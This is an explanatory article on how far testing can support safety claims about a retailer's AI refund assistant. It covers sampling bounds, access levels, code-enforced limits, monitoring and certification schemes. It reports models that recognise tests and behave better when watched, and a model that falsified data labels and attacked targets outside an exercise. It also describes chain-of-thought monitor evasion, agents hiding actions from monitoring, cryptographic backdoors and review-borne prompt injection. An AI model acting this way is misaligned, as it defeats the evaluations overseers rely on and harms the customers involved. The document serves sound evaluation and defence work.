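This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking. If a conversation picked at random from the 2,000 had come last, it would have added a new type of mistake to the list only if that type appears nowhere else in the sample. That is true of 12 of the 2,000 conversations, assuming at most one mistake per conversation. The real next conversation is in almost the same position, which is why the estimate works.

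Marcel Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to software testing in *STADS*, which treats a program's behaviours like the species an ecologist counts in a forest. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen.

At a million conversations a month, 0.6% means about 6,000 would show some type of failure that the test had missed. The estimate does not show whether these would be 6,000 cases of one type or a few cases each of many. It is also rough because it is based on only 12 types, so the real figure could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures. Counting late refunds for shoes and for coats as separate types will produce more types that occur once, and so a higher estimate, than counting them as one type.

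If the test finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, so the zero-failure bound is the better guide. Another option, using Böhme's approach, is to count all behaviours instead of only failures. The tester could sort the conversations by the sequence of tools the assistant called. If 12 sequences each occurred exactly once in 2,000 conversations, there is a 0.6% chance that the next conversation brings a new one. Any failure that always comes with a new sequence can be no more common than that. This works better for conventional programs than for the assistant, because a customer with a sad story can get a forbidden refund through the same tool calls as a legitimate refund.

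### When use differs from the test

Suppose that one in 100,000 refund requests involves a gift receipt in November, but one in five does in January. Suppose also that, when there is a gift receipt, the assistant always wrongly refunds the person who received the present instead of the person who paid for it. A random sample of 10,000 November requests has a 90% chance of containing no gift receipts. In that case, the tester would record a perfect score, even though the assistant would fail on a fifth of January's requests.

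Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, makes this general. Some set of inputs, the trigger, has probability at most *ε* in testing and at least *δ* in use. *L* is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. One system is safe, and a second is identical to it except on the trigger. The tester draws *m* random inputs from the test distribution and uses the results to estimate the average harm in use. Whatever method the tester chooses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

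(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

For the gift receipts, *ε* is 1 in 100,000, *m* is 10,000, *δ* is 0.2 and *L* is 1, so the expected error in the worse case is at least about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The proof relies on the nine tests out of ten in which no gift receipt turns up. In those tests, the good assistant and the bad one produce the same results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates are 0 and 20%, so the best single estimate is 10%, which is ten points off for either assistant. This argument puts the expected error at about nine points, twice what the formula guarantees, because Srivastava's derivation is loose by a factor of two.

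More random testing helps only slowly. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, the tester needs about 300,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one gift receipt. If the assistant mishandled only some gift receipts, finding a failure would take more requests.

Srivastava's examples come from ordinary applications. A benchmark may contain almost no abusive messages, while some users send mostly abuse. A self-driving car may pass tests that include hardly any snow, then go to a driver who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. But the theorem assumes that the tester knows nothing about use beyond the test distribution, and that the two systems behave identically outside the trigger. In the retailer's case, anyone who has worked in the shop in January could tell the tester about gift receipts, and ten handwritten probes would expose the fault. An assistant that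 mishandles gift receipts will quite likely also mishandle exchanges or gift cards, which do occur in November. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case systems and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

The theorem therefore matters most for changes that nobody anticipates, and attackers can cause such changes. If only one customer in ten million types the wording that wins a refund by chance, a random sample of any practical size is unlikely to contain it. But if somebody posts that wording on a forum for bargain hunters, thousands of people may paste it into the chat the following week. The trigger is then common, although nobody planted it and neither the model nor the retailer's rules have changed.

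The retailer can allow for some of this in its bound. Suppose it expects 2% of January's conversations to be of kinds that November's sample lacked, with the other 98% unchanged. The 3,000 clean conversations bound the failure rate for the 98% at 0.1%. The new kinds could fail every time, so the overall bound is about 2.1%, or 21,000 failures a month. If the tester then runs 300 realistic conversations of the new kinds without a failure, the bound for those kinds falls to 1% and the overall bound to about 0.12%. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.) These 300 well-chosen conversations lower the overall bound far more than another 30,000 from November would, though the hard part is guessing the 2% correctly.

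A skilled attacker does not draw requests at random, and Srivastava has a second theorem for testers who choose each query in light of earlier replies. It imagines a trigger scattered over all possible inputs by a random-looking rule, so that every query has the same probability *ε* of hitting it, however cleverly the tester chooses. The chance of finding the trigger in *m* queries is then at most *mε*, and the expected error is at least

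(*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*)

With the same numbers as before, this comes to about two in a million, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the first bound. It is so small because a trigger scattered this way is as rare in use as in testing, so missing it matters little on average. Srivastava points out that a trigger can be both hidden from an adaptive tester and common in use only if somebody on the deployment side knows something the tester doesn't.

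### Backdoors that queries cannot feasibly reveal

A dishonest programmer at the vendor could have such information. Suppose the programmer adds a line of code that grants any refund if the customer's message contains a certain string of 20 random letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ such strings. A scanner that had sent a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than a one in a billion chance of finding the right one, though a person reading the code might notice the line in an afternoon.

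Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model's trainer can hide such a backdoor much better. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone with a public key can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The modified model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the trainer's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The trainer of a loan-approval model could get any application accepted by making tiny changes to it. A tester who can query both the original and the modified model still cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

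The second construction is more disturbing because even someone with the model's full weights and training data cannot feasibly tell a backdoored version from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions for certain kinds of classifier much simpler than a language model.

Srivastava adds a version in which whoever controls the system's use holds the secret. Each input contains two strings, and the system misbehaves if a certain function turns the second string into the first. Anyone with the secret can find a matching second string for any first string, so every input in use can be a trigger. A tester who sends random pairs will almost never hit one. But a tester who can compute the function can trigger the misbehavior by picking any second string, computing the first from it and sending the pair.

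Nobody builds these by accident, and a retailer worried mainly about an overly generous assistant faces other problems that are more likely. But their existence means that while a scan can be good evidence about an honest vendor's mistakes, it cannot rule out deliberate sabotage, however many queries it sends.

### When the system recognises a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a product built to pass tests. In a notice of September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency described software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because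 the software would have run the controls fully each time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable emissions equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Anthropic's new model said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, much more often than earlier models. According to Anthropic, it generally behaved unusually well after noticing. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's recognition of tests and then saw its behaviour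 change. Even with the suppression, the model behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognition explains only part of its good results.

Anthropic suspects that the mechanism is fairly innocent, and that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more salient. But if the retailer's assistant behaves better in tests than in use, it will have a higher failure rate in use, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

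Newer models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. Apollo read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model stated that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting.

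In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A standard statistical calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.25% on that rate. Apollo nevertheless believes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days. More runs would have narrowed the statistical margin but would not have stopped the model from recognising tests.

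According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, so such monitors may increasingly fail to detect when it recognises a test. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That goes beyond the evidence, since a test built from real work can be much harder to recognise than a staged dilemma.

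OpenAI tried such a test on GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write a replacement using simulated tools. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. That is far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% of cases in which models had mistaken the original work for a test. When a judge model had to pick the real version from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

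The simulation also made it possible to check whether GPT-6 Astra did well because it recognised that it was being tested. The model drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. The improvement therefore does not seem to come from cases where the model openly recognised the test, though it could have recognised other tests without saying so.

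A system that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to be connected to the internet. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. This does not reassure the Institute, because models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing harm there.

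How much the retailer's bound changes depends on which conversations the assistant recognises as tests. Suppose it recognises half of the 3,000, never fails in those, and fails at its normal rate in the rest. Only 1,500 conversations then count as evidence, and the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would be tolerable. But an assistant is more likely to recognise a test in a crude attack than in a question about a parcel. If it recognises exactly the conversations in which it would otherwise have failed, the clean result is no evidence of a low failure rate. A tester with only the chat window cannot read the assistant's reasoning, so cannot tell which case applies.

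The code around the model can also recognise tests, even with simple rules, because a scan typically sends thousands of messages from one address, many of them copied from a public list. A dishonest vendor could send that traffic to a more cautious model, much as Volkswagen's software switched modes during emissions tests. A vendor might also treat testers differently without meaning to. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. If an application uses such flags, a tester's account may be flagged within the first few minutes, and all later probes would then test a stricter system than the one a fraudster with a new account would face.

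A few precautions make the assistant less likely to recognise a test. The tester can spread the probes over many new accounts, reuse real customers' wording, and fill the test shop with plausible names and order numbers. An invented customer at 14 Quillfeather Lane makes leaks easy to detect, but the odd address may also reveal the test. The retailer can copy OpenAI's check by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking somebody to pick out the tests. It can also compare how often the assistant takes routine steps. If the assistant asks for proof of identity in 99% of refund conversations in the test shop but in only 90% of similar ones on the live site, the test conditions differ from real use in some way that affects its behaviour.

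The most realistic test is to have staff buy things from the live shop and ask for refunds that the policy forbids. This is slow, and a hundred such attempts without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for such requests. It can still reveal a large difference between test and live behaviour. If the assistant refused every late refund in the test shop but grants one in ten to real customers, 29 live attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one forbidden refund.

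## What internal access, system design and monitoring add

Unlike an outsider who can only use the chat window, the retailer can ask the vendor for the system prompt and the logs, limit what the refund tool can do, and check refunds after customers have received them. These measures can support claims that no number of probes would, and they make some gaps in the probing matter less.

### Levels of access

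*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the support assistant.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would add for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | The tests described so far |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Better estimates of rare failures |
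| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, and a chance to suppress the model's recognition of tests |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | The system prompt, tool permissions, payment records and faults the vendor already knows about |

The first three levels of access are cumulative, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have the vendor's documents without the model's weights, or the reverse.

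Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits partly because testers have to guess which inputs matter and developers can tune a system to tests they know about. They also point out that a black-box tester cannot study the parts of a system separately, however many queries they send. If an attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter caught its answer, so they don't know whether the attack will work once the vendor replaces the filter.

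White-box access makes attacks more efficient. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would change the output, so an attack program can follow it towards a failure instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because text changes a whole token at a time, but programs can still use gradients to choose promising substitutions. Outsiders already get some of this benefit. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a program on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting attack on the closed models.

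An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's activations directly. If the model still refuses, an untried wording is less likely to make it comply. Further training on a few examples can reveal harmful abilities that earlier training had hidden but not removed.

Reading a model's internals might support claims about inputs that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could detect from the model's activations whether a user had sounded conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. But in practice an auditor can show only that particular classifiers failed, and the activations may still contain the information in a form those classifiers missed.

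Outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable kind for the retailer, and the easiest to get. Someone who reads the system prompt for ten minutes might notice that it omits the 30-day limit. A vendor that rents its model from another company cannot share the weights, but it can share its prompt, its code and its records of past failures.

### Black-box access as a minimum

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the trained model with three alternatives: the training data, the training procedure, and the model's architecture without its weights. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so none of the three determines how the trained model behaves. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who knew this could have asked the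 company to justify the weighting, but would have had to look at people's actual feeds to measure its effect.

Black-box tests also work on any model. The retailer can send the same 300 probes before and after the vendor switches to a different supplier, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. The tests are cheap enough to repeat often.

The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices and, citing Casper and colleagues, that deeper access may be more informative about how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues say deeper access is necessary but not sufficient for rigour. The papers still disagree about how much access to ask for. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the entire development process, because an audit that many companies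 can use cannot depend on the details of each system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes justify closer scrutiny.

How much access the retailer needs depends on the claim it wants to check. To estimate how often ordinary customers get wrong refunds, it needs a good sample and the payment records, and the model's weights would add little. To find out whether the vendor has planted a backdoor, it needs at least the code. If the backdoor is in the model, even the weights may not be enough.

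### What deeper access has found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly tested the value of different tools. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

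The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, but often didn't help on harder ones. A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

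This is evidence against the claim that testers with more access always find more, but it applies less to the retailer's chat window than the term "black-box" suggests. An outside tester there cannot remove the chat format, and so could not use the best tool in the study. The white-box results also depended on how well the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the agent then ignored or misread. A more capable investigator might do better with the same access.

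Reports from AI companies are more favourable to deep access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of the company's safeguards and details of their design. The Institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, including some on failures that would have been much harder to find from outside. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) likewise credits deeper access with revealing more sophisticated weaknesses. Neither company compared these results with those of equally skilled testers who worked for as long without the access, so the testers' skill and time may explain some of the findings.

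Access to a company's staff and code can also expose faults outside the model. Two nonprofits with such access found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring during a three-week pilot in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because many risks depend on a company's procedures and arise long before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but no test through a chat window could have found the monitoring gap that the pilot exposed.

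Time also limits what evaluators can do. Apollo and the UK Institute, for instance, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat model access, information and time as separate needs. They suggest that black-box access with little information may be enough for a minor update, but recommend grey-box access for a significant jump in capabilities and white-box access for a step-change.

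For now, developers mostly decide how much outsiders see. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting evaluators work inside their companies, but *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) points out that the companies keep considerable control over what those evaluators can examine and publish. The retailer is in a better position with its own vendor because it can write access into the contract before paying.

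### Limits enforced by code

A language model cannot move money by itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that the model only writes a request to use a tool, and the application's code decides whether to carry it out. The retailer can put a rule at that point:

`if refund_total > 50 and not staff_approved: reject`

The code will not pay more than $50 without approval, even if a customer completely fools the model. A reviewer can verify this by conventional means, checking that every route to the payment system passes through the rule and that approval comes from an employee's own login, not from text that the model can write. The limit also has to apply to the total for each order, or the assistant could refund a $200 coat in four payments of $50. Refunds of $50.00 and $50.01 are worth testing, and one test of each is enough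 because this code gives the same answer every time.

The rule doesn't stop a wrong refund of $40. The retailer's test of 3,000 conversations found no wrong refunds, but there could still be up to 1,000 a month, which would cost $50,000 at $50 each. The retailer needs both the code and the test to estimate its possible loss, because the code caps the cost of each mistake and the test gives only an upper estimate of how many occur in ordinary use.

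Code can enforce more of the returns policy when the database holds the relevant facts. It can reject refunds after 30 days, refuse a second refund on the same order, or hold a refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. It cannot check whether a vase arrived broken. If the policy lets customers keep broken goods, a person or the model has to judge the customer's claim, and if the model does it, the retailer still has to test the model's judgement.

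Human approval has limits too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An employee who approves 300 refund requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, may stop reading them.

Data leaks are easier to prevent in code than wrong refunds. For a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend either asking for the customer's credentials before such an action or keeping other customers' data out of the session. The retailer's order-lookup tool could take the customer's identity from the website login and ignore any name typed into the chat. Someone who claims to be another customer's husband would then learn nothing about her parcel, because the model never receives her order. This does not protect information that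 reaches the model in another way, such as through memory shared between conversations, or stop a thief who logs in with her password.

### A design that limits what untrusted text can cause

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planted instructions a low risk for the furniture chatbot, provided it doesn't read product reviews. The retailer's assistant does read them, so it needs protection against a review that contains "refund this order in full". Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES for this kind of problem. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and tracks the labels as the agent works.

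Suppose a customer asks what reviewers think of a jacket. The review tool returns the text, which FIDES labels untrusted and stores in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name. It can ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the reviews. The summary goes into another untrusted variable, and the application inserts it into the reply. The planted sentence may spoil the summary, but the main model, which can request refunds, never reads it. If the main model opens the variable, FIDES treats all its later requests as influenced by untrusted text, and a fixed rule blocks the refund.

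Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used in its hijacking tests. The undefended agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. With FIDES and its rules switched on, no attack succeeded. The table shows how much FIDES reduced the completion of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking.

| Simulated setting | Undefended agent | FIDES with its rules on |
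|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% to 50%. The paper emphasizes a more flattering figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that has to obey the same security rules. A company with no defence today would notice the drop in completion. GPT-4o is an old model. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, handled the variables better, and current models would probably lose less.

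The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A retailer has no such list of attacks and would have to work out which data an outsider could have written. If it labelled reviews as untrusted but forgot the gift message on an order, an attacker could put a malicious instruction there.

Costa and colleagues also assume that the user is honest, which rules out FIDES as a defence against a customer who lies to get a refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss designs for that case. In the strictest design, the model only matches the customer's message to one of a fixed list of actions and never writes a free reply. The customer can trigger only actions on the list, so each one has to be safe for any customer to request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe what these designs lose, such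 as the ability to handle requests nobody foresaw, but do not measure the losses.

### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant is in use, the retailer can read what customers ask in its logs instead of guessing. The logs include January's questions about gift receipts and real attempts at fraud, and the assistant is less likely to respond as if these conversations were tests. Monitoring can also reveal gradual changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change (for example, when the retailer adds a product range), from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes (for example, when it shortens the returns period).

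For refunds, monitoring can give a much tighter bound than the test did. Suppose the assistant issues 40,000 refunds a month. Every wrong refund must be among them, so the retailer can ignore the other 960,000 conversations. If employees check a random tenth of the refunds and recognise every wrong one, the chance that they miss all of *w* wrong refunds is

0.9ʷ

This falls below 5% when *w* reaches 29. After a clean month, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the assistant issued at most 28 wrong refunds, compared with the 1,000 that the test allowed. At two minutes per refund, the work takes about 130 hours a month. The bound applies to the month just ended, and to the next only if the assistant and its customers stay much the same.

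Some failures go unnoticed. A customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses will probably complain, while one who receives $40 by mistake probably won't, so complaints make the assistant look stricter than it is. Someone whose address the assistant gives to a stranger may never find out. The retailer can use a short program to check, for all million conversations, whether every order the assistant looked up belonged to the customer who was logged in. But the lookup log wouldn't show a leak from a shared memory, and employees who check refunds against the order record can't detect a lie about a broken vase.

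Monitoring also makes it harder to search for an attack. By the end of the UK Institute's work with OpenAI, its testers could still find ways around the full set of safeguards, but they set off many warnings while doing so. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. The retailer could suspend automatic refunds for any account that makes five forbidden requests in a week. That would hinder a fraudster who needs hundreds of attempts, unless they can spread them across many accounts. It would not stop somebody who copies a working message from a forum and succeeds on the first try.

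### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use them for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. AMLAS, a method for systems with machine learning components, adds requirements such as a plan for managing the training data. *Risk-based test framework* also cites work that asks developers to state their uncertainty in the argument and to reduce it with monitoring and backups.

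The retailer might argue that, from January to March 2027, wrong refunds by version 4.2 will cost it less than $50,000 a month and the assistant will not show one customer's orders to another. The table shows the parts of the argument.

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No order gets more than $50 in refunds without approval | Review and tests of the payment code | Another way to pay customers, such as store credit |
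| The model receives only the logged-in customer's orders | Review of the lookup tool; a check of every lookup | Another source of customer data, such as a shared memory |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations end in a wrong refund | 3,000 clean test conversations | A new model, a different mix of requests, or signs that the assistant recognised the test |
| Staff would stop a successful attack before it cost much | The 40-hour attack test; daily checks on a tenth of refunds; a switch that turns the refund tool off | An attack whose refunds look legitimate to the staff |

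Probe results support the third step and part of the fourth. They matter a great deal for estimating financial losses. With only the $50 limit, the retailer could lose up to $4 million a month if all 80,000 of its refund requests ended in wrong payments. The test lowers that maximum to $50,000 for ordinary use. For the privacy claim, probes are only a check on the code, and the argument would stand without them. A clean scan with stock probes would add little to any row.

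The retailer can also use the last column to decide what to do when something changes. If the vendor's supplier updates the model on 10 February, the third step fails that day, although the first two still hold. The retailer could lower the automatic limit to $20 until it has repeated the test.

Critics of safety cases argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find what they are looking for. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this objection and wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety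 case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, written by people who know the system and focused on its risks, rather than abolished. Defenders also reply that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. That seems right, but only if somebody with the time and incentive does attack it. There is little careful evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, since industries have usually adopted them along with other reforms.

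Cen and Alur's account of audits as statistical tests suggests presuming that a system does not comply until evidence shows that it does. This gives the company a reason to produce evidence, whereas a presumption of compliance rewards it for revealing as little as possible. The retailer can apply this safeguard by keeping the refund tool off until the vendor has supported every row of the table.

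The company can also pay someone outside the project to try to defeat the argument. That person might secretly add 20 wrong refunds to the sample that employees check and count how many they catch. If they catch only 12, a clean month is compatible with 48 wrong refunds instead of 28, and the eight they missed show which kinds of wrong refund they do not recognise.

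## Writing and judging a certificate

The retailer can read its own safety case in full, but people who rely on someone else's tests often see only a sentence or a badge. If the vendor of the support assistant advertises it as "independently certified safe against prompt injection", another shop choosing between vendors may read nothing further, so that one line has to convey the limits of the evidence. Accountants have more experience writing such statements than AI testers do.

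### How auditors word a conclusion

An auditor examines a sample of a company's records, then writes a conclusion that outsiders will rely on. Auditing standards distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and gives an opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

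Auditors also do a third kind of job, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out steps the client has agreed to and report what they found without drawing a conclusion. The table shows how each kind might apply to the support assistant.

| Form | Possible wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, version 4.2 does not refund more than $50 on an order without staff approval." | A review of the payment code and every route to it |
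| Limited assurance | "In 40 hours of attacks, nothing came to our attention to suggest that a customer can obtain a forbidden refund." | A record of the attacks by two skilled testers |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We ran these 60 probes on 7 December. The detectors flagged no replies." | A stock scan |

"Nothing came to our attention" fits many probe results better than "secure" does, because it describes a search that found nothing, while "secure" also covers attacks that nobody tried. But someone who barely looked can truthfully use the phrase. The international standard for work reported this way therefore requires the auditor to summarize the procedures, and an AI tester who borrows the phrase should do the same. A stock scan probably belongs in the last row, unless somebody has judged its probes sufficient for a conclusion about this particular assistant.

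A random sample can support a positive statement. The retailer's 3,000 clean conversations justify its claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations like November's end in a wrong refund. But auditing standards don't attach a percentage to either level of assurance, so 95% confidence in a failure rate is not automatically reasonable assurance.

Accountants have begun to certify AI systems themselves. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents. The partners call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA argues that accountants' credibility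 and skills suit them to the work. Their habits of independence and record-keeping should help, but a buyer still needs to check which of the three forms a report takes.

### What four schemes examine

Current schemes differ first in what they examine.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC runs the attacks; an audit firm reviews the controls | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
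| AILuminate | A chatbot's replies to single prompts | MLCommons, using hidden prompts | Until the system changes; each grade belongs to one benchmark version |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The model, training data and safety measures of a public AI service in China | The provider, a regulator or an outside evaluator | Until the next important model update |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | Three years, with yearly audits |

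AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, comes closest to the retailer's concerns because it covers unauthorised actions by agents and data leaks between customers. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas. According to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited audit firms, auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts. An auditor who reads the code could verify the retailer's $50 refund limit, which no tester can do through a chat window.

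AILuminate is a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it treats each system as a black box and sends it 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The system under test includes any filters and retrieved documents, so the grade can apply to a whole application. But each test consists of one prompt and one reply. The benchmark doesn't cover a fraudster who gradually persuades the assistant over ten turns, or the misuse of a refund tool.

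China's standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion, and regulators use it when companies register those services. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives the full text. The standard lists 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its main test scores the model's output before filtering. A pass is therefore evidence about the model, but the test would not reveal a fault in the retailer's prompt or its order-lookup tool.

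ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Aprio (2026), an accounting firm that certifies against the standard, describes the certificate as independent validation of that management system. Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the certificate contains no estimate of how often the assistant issues a wrong refund. It can remain valid when the vendor changes the model because it doesn't certify the model's behaviour.

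The audits that US frontier developers agreed to in 2026 also assess organisations. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such an audit might establish that OpenAI follows sound procedures before it releases a model, but it would not cover what a retailer's vendor then builds with that model, such as a tool that issues refunds without a limit.

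### What a pass allows

China's standard has the clearest numerical pass rule of the four. The provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could provoke risky answers and updates it at least once a month. People score the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and keyword rules or classifiers also score at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

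A model that only just passes the manual check, with 900 acceptable answers and 100 bad ones, has an exact 95% upper confidence bound of about 11.7% on its failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would pass one manual check about 17% of the time, though it would also have to pass the automated check.

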